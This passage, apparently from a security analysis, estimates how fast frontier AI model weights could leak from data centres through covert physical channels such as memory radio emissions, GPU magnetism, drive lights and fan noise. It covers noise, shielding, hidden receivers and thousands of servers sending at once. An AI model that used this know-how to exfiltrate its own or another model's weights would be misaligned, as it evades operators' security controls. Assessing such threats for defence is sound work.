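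Purpose-built links using light-emitting diodes (LEDs) have reached 500 megabits per second. The software in *LED-it-GO* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2017) was much slower because it could switch on a computer's drive-activity light only by making the drive read or write. The shortest flash on the main test machine lasted 0.18 milliseconds, which allowed up to 4,000 bit/s. Receiving data at that rate required a light sensor in line of sight. Video cameras could receive only 15 to 120 bit/s because they needed about two frames per bit. A rack of servers has many such lights, which could send data in parallel if the receiver could tell them apart.

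Radio channels are the fastest, because clocks and memory chips switch hundreds of millions of times a second and emit radio waves when they switch. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) sent data by switching memory activity on and off in three desktop computers. The receiver picked up 1,000 bit/s at 3 metres, with 2 to 4% of the bits wrong, and 100 bit/s at 7 metres, with no errors.

*TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) uses a video cable as the transmitter. Malware plays a specially made video, which makes the cable emit radio signals that receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio format for low-power devices, can decode. In a test of 1,000 packets, it delivered 21.6 kbit/s at 10 metres, not counting packets with errors. That is the most the LoRa format allows at the chosen setting, so the cable could perhaps transmit faster. However, servers in a data hall seldom have a monitor attached.

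Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos also used radio emissions from memory in *BitJabber* (2020). They reached 300 kbit/s with an antenna next to the computer and 100 kbit/s through a wall. The higher rate was 75 times that of the drive light, the fastest earlier channel in their comparison.

### Transfer times for the three files

The table shows how long each system, at its best rate, would take to send each of the three sizes of Kimi K3, on the generous assumption that the channel never stops and every bit is useful.

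| Physical effect | System | Year | Best rate | Distance | Full-size file (1.56 TB) | Strongly compressed (403 GB) | Speculative minimum (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | BitWhisper | 2015 | 8 bits per hour | up to 40 cm | 178 million years | 46 million years | 4 million years |
| Fan noise | Fansmitter | 2016 | 900 bits per hour | 1 m | 1.6 million years | 410,000 years | 35,000 years |
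| GPU magnetism | MagWhisper | 2026 | 133 bit/s | 10 cm | 3,000 years | 770 years | 67 years |
| Power lines | PowerHammer | 2018 | 1 kbit/s | tap on the computer's cable | 395 years | 102 years | 8.9 years |
| Memory radio | RAMBO | 2024 | 1 kbit/s | 3 m | 395 years | 102 years | 8.9 years |
| Drive light | LED-it-GO | 2017 | 4 kbit/s | line of sight | 99 years | 26 years | 2.2 years |
| Video-cable radio | TEMPEST-LoRa | 2025 | 21.6 kbit/s | 10 m | 18 years | 4.7 years | 150 days |
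| Memory radio | BitJabber | 2020 | 100 kbit/s | through a 15 cm wall | 4 years | 373 days | 32 days |
| Memory radio | BitJabber | 2020 | 300 kbit/s | point-blank | 481 days | 124 days | 11 days |

To finish within a year, a channel would need to carry 395 kbit/s for the full-size file, 102 kbit/s for the strongly compressed one and 8.9 kbit/s for the speculative minimum. For the full-size file, TEMPEST-LoRa comes closest but is too slow by a factor of 18. The drive light is too slow by a factor of about 100, RAMBO and PowerHammer by about 400, MagWhisper by about 3,000 and BitWhisper by 178 million.

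Compression shortens these times, but most remain too long to be practical. The drive light would still need 26 years to send the strongly compressed file. It could send the speculative minimum of 35 GB in 2.2 years, and TEMPEST-LoRa could do so in five months, but no one has shown a working model of that size. Heat, fan noise and magnetism are far too slow to send even 35 GB.

File size alone does not rule out BitJabber, however. At its best rate, it could send the strongly compressed file in about four months and the full-size file in about 16 months.

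### MagWhisper

MagWhisper transmits from a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. A desktop graphics card draws 100 to 450 watts at 12 volts, which means 8 to 38 amperes in the wires that supply it. The magnetic field around a long straight wire is

B = μ₀I / 2πr

where I is the current, r is the distance from the wire and μ₀ is a constant of nature. For 30 amperes at 10 cm this gives 60 microtesla, about as strong as the Earth's own field. Low-frequency fields also pass through concrete and through many of the metal enclosures that block radio.

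Xiao and colleagues encoded data in the frequency of the magnetic field rather than its strength, because other components disturb the strength. They measured disturbances of up to 4 microtesla at 30 cm from an idle machine. Their program alternates between reading the card's memory and doing arithmetic, which makes the current ripple at a steady rate of several hundred hertz. Changing the proportion of the two kinds of work changes this rate, so one frequency can stand for 0 and another for 1.

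The time a receiver needs to tell two frequencies apart limits the data rate. As a rule of thumb, it needs about 1/Δf seconds for tones that differ by Δf hertz, so tones 130 hertz apart allow roughly 130 symbols per second. In line with this, the measured average error rate rose to 7.9% when the researchers pushed the rate above 147 bit/s.

In tests on three desktop graphics cards, none of them a data-centre GPU, a magnetic sensor that costs about $3 received data at just over 130 bit/s from 10 cm outside the computer. The share of wrong bits was 1.2% for the GTX 1080 Ti, 3.0% for the RTX 2070 and 1.3% for the RTX 3060 Ti. Each figure comes from 10,000 bits, or about 75 seconds of transmission.

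The trial thefts ran at lower rates. In one, the sensor was behind a 25 cm concrete wall, and in the other, the computer was inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The stolen data were 512 bytes of personal details and a 256-byte private key. At 72 bit/s, 2.7% of the bits arrived wrong through the wall and 0.9% from the cage. Adding an error-correcting code that uses three of every seven bits for checks reduced the useful rate to 41 bit/s, and the recovered data then matched the originals exactly.

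At 41 bit/s, sending the private key takes 50 seconds, and sending the full-size file would take about 9,600 years. At the top rate of 133 bit/s, without error correction, the file would take about 3,000 years. Xiao and colleagues suggest that using four frequencies instead of two could double the speed, which would reduce the time to about 1,500 years. Even a perfectly efficient channel with 1 kilohertz of bandwidth and a signal 100 times stronger than the noise would carry only 6.7 kbit/s and need 59 years. MIRI leaves magnetic channels out of its proposed defences because their low frequencies limit how much data they can carry.

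The transmission also takes up GPU time. The data rate is roughly proportional to the share of the GPU that the malware occupies, so malware that left nine-tenths of the GPU free for its normal work would need about 30,000 years to send the weights.

Xiao and colleagues also received the signal by radio. The same program changes the radio emissions of the card's memory, and with a directional antenna they picked these up from as far as 14 metres away, with less than 0.7% of the bits wrong. The rate was still 133 bit/s because the program was still sending only 133 symbols per second.

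### BitJabber

A clock signal synchronizes a computer's memory chips, and it ran at 800 megahertz in one of the machines that Zhan and colleagues tested. The clock emits very weak radio waves at that frequency, and activity in the memory slightly changes their strength. If a program accesses memory at a steady rate, such as 2.86 million times a second, fainter tones appear 2.86 megahertz above and below the clock's frequency. A slower rate moves the tones closer to the clock's frequency, so the receiver can identify the rate from the position of the tones.

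One round of accesses takes about 350 nanoseconds, so nearly 30 rounds fit in a 10-microsecond symbol. At that length the program sends 100,000 symbols per second, compared with one every four seconds for a fan-based channel. Choosing between two rhythms encodes one bit per symbol, or 100 kbit/s, and choosing among eight encodes three bits, or 300 kbit/s. The program needs only ordinary user privileges.

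Part of BitJabber's advantage over earlier memory channels comes from reversing the effect of spread-spectrum clocking. To comply with limits on radio interference, manufacturers make the clock's frequency drift slightly up and down, which spreads its energy over a band so that no single frequency is too strong. This also makes the signal harder to pick out of the noise. But the drift repeats in a regular pattern, so the receiver can estimate and reverse it, which concentrates the clock's energy again and spreads out noise from other sources.

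The 2020 tests used two Dell office desktops with DDR3, an older generation of memory, in an ordinary office with plenty of background radio. The researchers put the antenna close to the computer, at the spot where the signal was strongest. At 300 kbit/s, 0.94% of the bits were wrong on one machine and about 0.1% on the other. They then moved the antenna to the next room, behind a 15 cm concrete wall, with the computer half a metre from the wall on the other side. At 100 kbit/s with two rhythms, fewer than 0.5% of the bits were wrong.

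In their longer 2022 paper, Zhan and colleagues showed that BitJabber also worked on a desktop with newer DDR4 memory. They found that the wall made little difference to the signal and that distance mattered much more. They report 1 kbit/s at 6 metres, with about 0.1% of the bits wrong. TEMPEST-LoRa is much faster, reaching 21.6 kbit/s at 10 metres. Zhan and colleagues write that servers emit about as strongly as desktops, but all three of their test machines were desktops.

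Errors slow the theft only slightly at close range. At an error rate of 0.94%, the full-size file would arrive with about 117 billion wrong bits, which would damage many of its weights. A perfect error-correcting code would use about 8% of the transmission to fix them, lengthening the transfer from 481 days to about 520. Practical codes need somewhat more. At the second machine's error rate of 0.1%, a perfect code would use only about 1%.

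MIRI's May 2026 survey still uses BitJabber as its example of radio signals from computer memory, and still cites 1 kbit/s for power lines when the attacker has no special hardware.

### What a best laboratory rate measures

The headline rate of a covert channel is usually the highest speed at which a short message arrived with few errors. Fansmitter's 900 bits per hour is based on a transmission of eight bits, and the error-free test in *Bit2Watt* lasted half a second. Guri and colleagues show the drive light's 4,000 bit/s with a simple alternating pattern of flashes. The largest item in RAMBO's list of transfer times is a 40,000-bit document, which takes 40 seconds at 1,000 bit/s. K3's full-size file is about 300 million times larger than that document. A transfer lasting months has to get through restarts, software updates and repairs, and the receiver has to stay in place the whole time.

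Some of the transmitted bits are also overhead. Fansmitter sends data in 16-bit frames, and four bits of each frame are a fixed pattern that lets the receiver adjust to the fan. That leaves 675 useful bits per hour out of 900. The drive-light channel has less overhead, at 24 of every 280 bits in its fixed-length frames.

Other programs running on the sending computer may also slow a covert channel that signals through memory accesses. Zhan and colleagues traced BitJabber's errors to three causes: a weak signal, occasional shifts in the rhythm of memory accesses, and occasional failures to load the next piece of data in time, which make the sending program transmit the wrong symbol. The last two arise inside the computer and occur even with the antenna right beside it. The researchers suspect that the rhythm shifts more often when other programs are using the memory, but they ran all their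 tests on computers that were doing little else. Guri likewise warns that heavy memory use by other software could interrupt RAMBO's signal. A server that runs a frontier model is likely to have very busy memory, so BitJabber would probably be slower there, though the experiments don't show by how much.

Published rates for the same system can differ widely. Zhan and colleagues list GSMem, an earlier channel that also uses memory emissions, at 1,000 bit/s over 5.5 metres, while Xiao and colleagues list it at 2 bit/s over 1 metre. The difference is probably due to the receiver, since a laboratory radio picks up far more than a phone does. When Zhan and colleagues rebuilt GSMem on their own three machines, its error rate at 1,000 bit/s ranged from zero to 4.67%. The rate depends on the computer, the receiver, the room and the error rate the researchers accepted.

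All of this suggests that a real theft would be slower than the table shows. But a laboratory rate isn't an upper limit either, because another experiment may send data much faster using the same effect. RAMBO and BitJabber both signal through the radio emissions of a desktop computer's memory. In 2024, Guri found that RAMBO's error rate was mostly above 5% at 5 kbit/s and faster, and blamed a weak signal. Zhan and colleagues had already used BitJabber in 2020 to send 100 to 300 kbit/s with under 1% of the bits wrong.

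Zhan and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at 300 kbit/s. Shorter symbols would have made the timing too uneven, because each round of memory accesses takes a few hundred nanoseconds. More than eight rhythms would have overlapped, because eight already filled nearly all of the 25 megahertz they were observing. Both limits depend on the equipment, and the researchers expect that more powerful computers and better radios could reach higher rates.

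The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives no reason to treat 300 kbit/s as the maximum for memory radio. In a band of 25 megahertz, that rate in principle needs a signal only about 1/120 as strong as the noise. If the signal were as strong as the noise across the whole band, the capacity would be 25 megabits per second, and sending the full-size file would take six days. With a signal a tenth as strong as the noise, it would take 42 days. A real program would be considerably slower than these limits, because it can only choose when to access memory and cannot shape the radio wave freely.

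The table is therefore a more reliable guide to future rates for some physical effects than for others. Heat channels can't become fast enough, because air and metal will always take minutes to warm and cool, and a fan will always need time to change speed. Light and radio are already fast enough to carry terabytes, and the delay comes from the steps between the software and the signal, which a better technique or newer hardware could shorten. BitJabber's existing rate is already high enough to move a compressed frontier model in months, so its practicality depends on whether a thief could get a receiver close enough to a busy server and keep it there.

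## What distance, metal and a hall full of GPUs do to the rate

BitJabber reached 300 kbit/s with the antenna at the best spot beside an almost idle desktop. In an AI data centre, the thief would have to pick up the signal from a metal-cased server under heavy load, in a room with hundreds like it. The argument from size relies on the assumption that these conditions would make covert channels much slower.

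No published test of these channels appears to have been done in a working GPU hall. Researchers worked in laboratories and offices, mostly with desktop computers, and the most crowded test room was a library room with 40 identical desktops. The assumption is therefore based on physics and on extrapolation from much smaller rooms.

### When the signal is weaker than the noise

A strong signal can lose most of its power with only a modest drop in speed, but losses slow the transfer much more once the noise is stronger than the signal. With 100 kilohertz of bandwidth, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to −10 dB cuts the channel capacity from 666 to about 14 kbit/s. The strongly compressed file (403 GB) would take 56 days at 20 dB, 7.4 years at −10 dB and 71 years at −20 dB.

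For a signal far below the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula simplifies to

C ≈ 1.44 × B × S/N

so ten times the noise means ten times the wait. Noise usually fills the whole band, which means that doubling the bandwidth B also doubles the noise N, and the two cancel. What remains is the signal power that reaches the receiver, divided by the noise power in each hertz.

A wide channel can still be fast when its signal is weaker than the noise, though. With perfect coding in BitJabber's 25-megahertz band, the strongly compressed file would take more than a year only if the signal were about 350 times weaker than the noise (−25 dB). In a more extreme case, MIRI calculates that holding a channel with 1 gigahertz of bandwidth to 1 kbit/s takes a signal more than a million times weaker than the noise (−62 dB). Noise in a hall therefore keeps a wide channel slow only if it exceeds the signal by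 a large factor.

### Distance, walls and metal cases

In open space, the power of a radio wave falls with the square of the distance, so moving the antenna from 30 cm to 3 metres weakens the signal by 20 dB. A metal case weakens it further. In BitJabber's first tests, the signal from metal-cased desktops was usable up to about 3 metres. When tempered glass replaced one metal panel, the antenna picked up a strong signal from more than 8 metres away.

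In later tests, Zhan and colleagues found no antenna position beyond 4 metres that gave a usable signal from their two metal-cased computers. The signal from a third computer, in a case of metal and plastic, was still easy to receive at 6 metres, the longest distance their space allowed. The antenna was also harder to place at longer distances, because a computer radiates more strongly in some directions than in others.

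If the signal falls with the square of the distance, the difference between 3 and 8 metres means that the metal panel blocked at least six-sevenths of the power, or about 8.5 dB. This is weak shielding compared with some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification, which, according to MIRI, tests suggest weaken radio signals by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion. An ordinary computer case has gaps and ventilation holes, and is designed to meet radio-interference rules rather than to prevent data leaks.

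A server can comply with radio emission rules and still emit enough for a nearby receiver to pick up a covert signal in a quiet place. For frequencies between 216 and 960 megahertz, US rules allow commercial equipment to produce a field of 210 microvolts per metre at a distance of 10 metres. A device that produced this field in every direction would radiate about 0.15 microwatts. At 3 metres, a simple antenna tuned to 800 megahertz would collect about 15 trillionths of a watt, or roughly 150 times the thermal noise in a 25-megahertz band. A covert signal would be weaker, since memory activity changes only part of the clock's emission. The noise from everything else in the hall matters more, and none of these experiments measured radio noise beside a GPU rack.

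Tests through walls have given mixed results. Zhan and colleagues found that their office wall made little difference. In *FreeEM*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2024) put obstacles between a receiver and four computers that were signalling through their memory from 4 metres away. The receiver read 99.4% of the symbols correctly through glass, 98.6% through wood and 90.2% through a concrete wall. Concrete varies in thickness and steel content, so neither result is much of a guide to the wall of a particular data centre.

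By contrast, distance disrupts magnetic signals much more than metal does. When Xiao and colleagues put metal, glass, wood or plastic in front of MagWhisper's sensor, the error rate stayed below 1.6%. At 72 bit/s, the error rate was under 1% at 10 cm but 5.5% at 35 cm, the longest distance in their magnetic tests. Even a perfect error-correcting code would have to use about 31% of the transmission to correct a 5.5% error rate, which leaves 50 useful bits per second.

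The signal would probably weaken quickly beyond 35 cm. The field of a single long wire falls in inverse proportion to distance, but a graphics card's supply current returns through neighbouring wires, and the two fields largely cancel. The remaining field falls with the square of the distance, so the signal would be about 40 dB weaker at ten times the distance.

MagWhisper's radio variant carried data from a GPU across 14 metres at the same 133 bit/s. Each symbol lasts about 7.5 milliseconds, which gives the receiver plenty of time to collect a weak signal, so the result doesn't show that a faster program could reach as far. Xiao and colleagues also note that this variant requires a computer without electromagnetic shielding.

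### Neighbouring servers on the same clock

Radio channels face a particular problem in a data centre because it contains many copies of the same machine. Memory chips run at a small number of standard clock speeds, so identical servers all emit around the same frequencies. Yu and colleagues found that when two nearby computers signalled at once by switching memory activity on and off, the share of wrongly read pulses rose from 0.22% to 41%. Random guessing would give 50%. If the errors were independent, a perfect error-correcting code could recover only about 2.3 useful bits from every 100 pulses, compared with about 98 before, so a transfer would take more than 40 times as long.

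In that test the second computer was also running the covert program. Ordinary memory traffic is less regular, but it changes the emissions of the same clocks and would probably interfere with BitJabber. Zhan and colleagues found that random noise has only a slight effect on BitJabber's receiver, which reverses the clock's drift, but that noise drifting in the same pattern as the clock is effective at raising the error rate. They suggest generating such noise as a defence, but a hall full of identical servers may already produce similar noise.

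A simple model gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a receiver is equally far from a number of identical servers. One of them is sending, and each of the others adds noise as strong as the signal, spread evenly over a 25-megahertz band. With perfect coding, the limits are:

| Identical servers in range | Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity | Time for the strongly compressed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 dB | 25 Mbit/s | 1.5 days |
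| 10 | −9.5 dB | 3.8 Mbit/s | 10 days |
| 100 | −20 dB | 360 kbit/s | 103 days |
| 1,000 | −30 dB | 36 kbit/s | 2.8 years |
| 10,000 | −40 dB | 3.6 kbit/s | 28 years |

Physics alone therefore doesn't rule out a transfer amid noise from a hundred nearby servers. Distant servers would add less noise than modelled, and racks would block some of it. Small manufacturing differences also give each machine a slightly different clock frequency, which might help a receiver separate their signals.

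But no existing method comes near these limits. BitJabber needs a clear signal because its receiver must track the clock's drift before reversing it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *When LoRa Meets EMR* that such tracking is impossible when the signal is deep in the noise. A thief using BitJabber as published might therefore receive nothing at a signal-to-noise ratio where the table allows hundreds of kilobits per second.

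Yu and colleagues found that a receiver very close to one sender could miss the others completely. In a hall, the signal from a server nearer the antenna could drown out the signal from the one that holds the stolen data.

### Fans, power swings and busy processors

Noise from other machines also interferes with sound channels. Ordinary server rooms measure around 70 to 80 decibels, with most of the energy at low frequencies, where fans hum. AI servers are louder. NVIDIA's *Sound Mitigation* rates the total sound output of one DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, at 98.7 dB with its fans at 80% power, and says levels up to 106 dB are possible. Sound power adds up, so n identical servers are 10 log₁₀(n) decibels louder than one. For 32 servers this gives 113.75 dB. If one of the 32 signalled with its fans, the other 31 would together be about 15 dB louder. A microphone could filter out other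 pitches, but identical fans at similar speeds hum at much the same pitch.

Newer servers also need fans less. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* says its GB200 racks are cooled by both liquid and air, and M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025) puts the split for the later GB300 racks at 90% liquid and 10% air. Both still have some fans. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, its Rubin servers are cooled entirely by liquid and have sealed front panels instead of the perforated ones on air-cooled servers.

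A fully liquid-cooled server has no fans for a covert channel to use as a transmitter. The sealed panel might also reduce radio leakage, depending on its material and on the other openings in the case. Removing the fans makes little difference to weight theft, since Fansmitter would need 35,000 years to send even 35 GB in a quiet room.

The workload's own power swings interfere with covert power channels. During training, GPUs alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at low power. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU's consumption can swing from peak to idle within milliseconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz within the high-power phase.

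These frequencies are lower than MagWhisper's tones, which lie at several hundred hertz or more, so a receiver can filter out much of the interference. Some remains because a swing that takes only a few milliseconds also contains energy at hundreds of hertz. Bit2Watt, which varies a GPU's load to send 100 bit/s, has the same problem.

Interference is worst where one cable carries the power for many machines. In a single large training run, thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power draw together, so 10,000 of them produce a swing 10,000 times as large as one GPU's. Fluctuations from independent jobs partly cancel out. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) gives the usual planning assumption, that fluctuations from N independent jobs grow only as the square root of N, and examines whether a shared power cap could synchronize the jobs. Under that assumption, 10,000 independent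 sources of equal size would together fluctuate 100 times as much as one. A tap at the building's electrical panel would have to pick out one GPU's signal from this interference, and PowerHammer's rate fell from 1,000 to 10 bit/s at such a panel even in an ordinary building.

Operators are also trying to remove these swings to protect the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program on the GPUs that completely smoothed out the pulses from training. This would help the thief by lowering the noise at the panel. EasyRider instead puts filters and energy storage in each rack to weaken fast changes before they reach the building's wiring. That hardware would probably weaken a covert power signal too, unless the thief could tap the cable between the server and the filters.

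A busy processor also interferes with the sending program. Shen and colleagues designed their memory channel to slow down as other programs compete for the processor. It sends 14 bit/s on a lightly loaded machine, 6 bit/s on a fully loaded one and 1.25 bit/s on an overloaded one. A faster channel such as BitJabber might be affected more, because it has to keep its timing steady over hundreds of nanoseconds. Zhan and colleagues point out that the sender could instead measure how busy the memory is and send only when it is quiet. On a server that is quiet a tenth of the time, the theft would then take ten times as long.

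*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) notes that every training step waits for the slowest GPU. A covert program that slowed one GPU by competing for resources would therefore slow the whole run, which engineers are more likely to notice than a single slow GPU.

### Slower signals that reach further

Some radio systems use spread-spectrum coding to receive signals far weaker than the noise. The LoRa format does this with chirps, which are tones whose frequency rises steadily across a band. Because the chirp's shape is known in advance, the receiver can gather the energy of the whole sweep at a single frequency while the noise stays spread out. Shen and colleagues applied the same principle in EMLoRa, a covert channel that uses ordinary computer memory as its transmitter.

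The frequency at which each chirp starts encodes the data. With 128 possible starting frequencies, a chirp carries seven bits, and at half a second per chirp the rate is 14 bit/s. For weaker signals, EMLoRa uses four-second chirps that carry five bits each, or 1.25 bit/s. The receiver collects eight times as much energy from a chirp eight times as long, so it can read a signal about eight times weaker, but the data rate falls elevenfold.

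Outdoors, a small antenna received 14 bit/s from 40 to 73 metres away, depending on the computer, and 1.25 bit/s from 74 to 137 metres. In the library, with all 40 desktops writing to memory at the same clock frequency as the sender, more than 95% of the packets arrived even after the researchers added noise to imitate a 62 dB loss of signal. They also wrapped a server in thick aluminium foil, which weakened its signal by about 70 dB. At five of the twelve places they tried, in the hall and other rooms, the receiver still got more than 8.6 bit/s, but at three it got nothing.

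A rate of 14 bit/s is too slow for stealing terabytes. A 256-bit encryption key would take 18 seconds, but the 35 GB file would take about 630 years and the strongly compressed file about 7,300 years.

Better coding can't remove the trade-off. The low-signal formula implies that each bit must reach the receiver with an energy of at least 0.69 times the noise power per hertz. If the signal becomes a thousand times weaker, collecting that energy takes a thousand times as long. Spread-spectrum coding lets a receiver work with such a weak signal, but it doesn't reduce the energy needed per bit.

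A strong enough signal allows short chirps, which can carry data faster than EMLoRa did. *TEMPEST-LoRa* got such a signal from a video cable, but it is hard to get one out of a server that has no video cable attached.

### Why a hall might be easier than it looks

MagWhisper's tests used desktop graphics cards, which typically draw 100 to 450 watts. Data-centre GPUs draw more. Operators of the 100-megawatt cluster first allowed 960 watts for each GB200 GPU and later found room for more. A magnetic field grows in proportion to current, and signal power grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current would quadruple the rate of a channel whose signal is far weaker than the noise.

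But more watts don't necessarily mean more current in the supply wires. AI racks commonly distribute power at around 50 volts, so a 960-watt load draws about 19 amperes, while a 450-watt desktop card at 12 volts draws about 38 amperes. The current is much larger close to the chip, where the voltage is lower, but it flows in short loops whose fields fade quickly with distance.

Radio emissions could also be stronger or weaker. Shen and colleagues estimated an indoor range of up to 250 metres for a server, longer than for their laptops and desktop, despite its aluminium case. The server had four memory channels, and the other machines had two. But it used ordinary memory modules, while the processors that accompany the GPUs in GB200 racks use low-power memory. Zhan and colleagues expect devices with such memory to emit less. In Shen and colleagues' outdoor tests, a laptop with low-power memory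 reached 40 metres at 14 bit/s, compared with 72.5 metres for a machine with standard DDR3. That difference corresponds to about 5 dB in open space, which would slow a weak channel roughly threefold but not stop it.

Noise can also hide the thief's signal. In *NoiseHopper*, Bari and Sen built a transmitter that jumps rapidly between frequencies so that its signal resembles stray peaks in the background. It sent up to 100 kbit/s and had a range of about 5.5 metres. They used a type of small microcontroller common in embedded devices, and avoided the processor and memory because other software can disturb them. The result is evidence that a fairly fast signal can be hard to recognise, but not that a GPU server can produce one.

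EMLoRa was also hard to detect. The two detectors Shen and colleagues tried worked reliably only when the signal had lost no more than 12 to 18 dB. The intended receiver, which had the secret pattern used in the chirps, worked despite a simulated loss of 78 dB.

In principle, a hidden signal could be faster than EMLoRa. In a 25-megahertz band, a signal with 1% of the noise power has a capacity of about 360 kbit/s. It would raise the total power in the band by 1%, and changes in the servers' workload might well vary the noise by more than that. The calculation again assumes perfect coding, which nobody has achieved with a computer's memory as the transmitter.

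A hall might not protect the weights, mainly because the receiver could be inside it. If an accomplice hid an antenna 30 cm from a server instead of 3 metres away, the received signal would be 20 dB stronger, which raises the rate a hundredfold when the signal is far below the noise. The receiver could store the data and the accomplice could carry it out later, since 403 GB fits on a memory card. A close antenna also makes it easier to distinguish the target from other servers. If the target is 10 cm away and another server is 50 cm away, the target's signal arrives 25 times stronger. But in a densely packed rack the next server may be almost as close, and the metal case would still weaken the signal. With the receiver this close, BitJabber's point-blank rate is a fair comparison on distance, but its test machines were idle and had no identical neighbours.

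## Whether thousands of servers can transmit at once

The transfer times so far assume that one machine sends the whole file. A frontier cluster has thousands of machines running nearly the same software, and malware that infects one could perhaps infect many. If one server can send 1 kbit/s, 10,000 servers should together send 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Each would send a different 156-megabyte slice of the full-size file, and the transfer would take 14 days instead of 395 years.

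*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of 10,000 servers each leaking a ten-thousandth of the weights, so that the theft finishes before anyone can intervene. There, the data leave over the network, where each server has its own connection. Covert physical channels usually lack this separation, so their rates add up only if the receiver can tell the transmitters apart by frequency, position or time of transmission.

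Having servers take turns gains little. If 10,000 servers each send for a ten-thousandth of the time, their total rate is still 1 kbit/s, the same as one server sending continuously. Taking turns does help when each server can send only occasionally, for example because its memory is usually busy. If ten servers each had idle memory for a tenth of the time, at random moments, at least one could send about two-thirds of the time.

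### Many radio transmitters and one antenna

Suppose that K servers send different data in the same radio band, and that each signal reaches the antenna with power S. The powers of independent signals add up, so the antenna receives KS in total. A single transmitter of that power could send the same combined signal, so the K servers together cannot exceed its capacity:

total rate = B log₂(1 + KS/N)

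*Multiuser capacity and opportunistic communication*, a chapter of a textbook on wireless communication, shows that ideal coding can reach this shared limit. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, one server alone could send log₂(101), or 6.7 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. A thousand such servers could together send log₂(100,001), or 16.6 bits per second per hertz. That total is only 2.5 times what one server could send alone, so each server's rate falls to a 400th of what it would be alone.

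To reach the limit, the receiver can decode one server's data while treating the others as noise, reconstruct that server's signal, subtract it and move on to the next. The textbook gives an example with a strong signal of 20 dB and a weak one of 0 dB. If the receiver treats the strong signal as noise, the weak transmitter can send only 0.014 bits per second per hertz. Subtracting the strong signal first raises that to 1 bit per second per hertz, as much as if the weak transmitter were alone.

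A simpler receiver that never subtracts anything does much worse. As the number of transmitters grows, the total data rate levels off at 1.44 bits per second per hertz. A thousand servers at 20 dB would then send less data in total than one of them alone.

With thousands of signals, the subtraction also has to be very accurate. If it left 1% of each signal's power behind, what remained of the other 999 signals would be ten times as strong as the last server's signal, and that server's rate would drop from 6.7 to 0.14 bits per second per hertz. *Capacity of Gaussian Many-Access Channels* (2016) also proves that when the number of transmitters grows in proportion to the length of their messages, decoding standard random codes one after another cannot reach the shared limit. A theft that lasts weeks allows very long messages, so inaccurate subtraction is probably the larger obstacle.

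Parallel transmission helps far more when each signal is weak. The table gives the shared limit in bits per second per hertz.

| Signal from each server | 1 server | 1,000 servers | 10,000 servers | Gain from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 6.66 | 16.6 | 19.9 | 3 |
| 0 dB | 1.00 | 9.97 | 13.3 | 13 |
| −20 dB | 0.0144 | 3.46 | 6.66 | 464 |
| −40 dB | 0.00014 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 6,900 |

At −40 dB the rates nearly multiply, because the signals are too weak to interfere much with one another. But the 10,000 servers together transmit only as fast as one server would at 0 dB. A thief could get the same improvement by moving the antenna from 10 metres to 10 cm from a single server, if signal power falls with the square of the distance.

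The shared limit assumes perfect coding, and published channels fall far below it. BitJabber sends 300 kbit/s in a 25-megahertz band, or 0.012 bits per second per hertz. By the formula, 1,000 servers at 20 dB could together send 415 Mbit/s in that band, enough to move the full-size file in about eight hours. The formula shows that extra servers add little once a single server uses the band well, but it does not rule out 10,000 slow transmitters adding up to 10 Mbit/s.

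In practice, malware can do little to keep identical servers' signals apart. With only two nearby computers signalling at once, Yu and colleagues' receiver misread 41% of the pulses. BitJabber's eight rhythms nearly filled the band, which leaves little room for other servers. Four servers using two rhythms each could fit, if the receiver managed to follow four drifting clocks. They would send 100 kbit/s each, or 400 kbit/s in total, compared with 300 kbit/s for one server using all eight rhythms.

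### Extra bandwidth and extra antennas

Giving each server its own frequency within the same band does not raise the shared limit. With 1,000 servers at 20 dB, each would have a thousandth of the band. If it could concentrate all its power there, its signal would be 100,000 times as strong as the noise in that slice. The total would again be 16.6 bits per second per hertz.

Servers whose memory runs at different clock speeds emit in different bands, and the capacities of separate bands add up. But operators tend to buy large numbers of identical machines, so using several bands might only double or triple the total capacity.

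More antennas allow a receiver to separate transmitters by position. Each signal reaches the antennas with a slightly different pattern of strengths and delays, so the receiver can combine the antennas' outputs to cancel the unwanted signals. According to *MIMO IV*, another chapter of the same textbook, the number of streams that can be received this way without limiting one another is the number of antennas or the number of transmitters, whichever is smaller. Separating 1,000 servers therefore takes 1,000 antennas.

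The transmitters must also be distinguishable from where the antennas are. An 800-megahertz wave is about 37 cm long, and the servers in a rack can be only a few centimetres apart, so it would be hard to separate the signals of neighbouring servers using distant antennas. Separating signals gains little anyway when they are far below the noise, but extra antennas still help because they collect more power. Ten antennas can raise the data rate of a very weak signal about tenfold.

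The thief could instead put a receiver right beside each server, where that server's signal is much stronger than the others. Metal sheets between the racks, which MIRI proposes for blocking strong signals over short distances, would make this easier by keeping one rack's signal out of a receiver hidden in the next. This approach comes closest to letting the thief add the servers' radio rates together, but it requires one hidden receiver for every server or small group of servers.

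### Lights and cameras

Light suits parallel transmission much better than radio does. A lens focuses each lamp onto a different part of the camera's sensor, so one camera can read many lamps at once without the calculations that radio requires.

In *xLED*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) sent data through the status lights of three home routers, each with seven or eight lights that software could control. They acknowledge that home routers are not typical of air-gapped networks, but they wanted to measure only the lights. The software turned a light on for 1 and off for 0. A camera needed two to three frames to read each bit reliably, so its frame rate limited the transmission speed.

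Guri and colleagues list rates for one lamp and for eight. The table extends them to 10,000 lamps, on the assumption that every lamp is clearly visible to the cameras.

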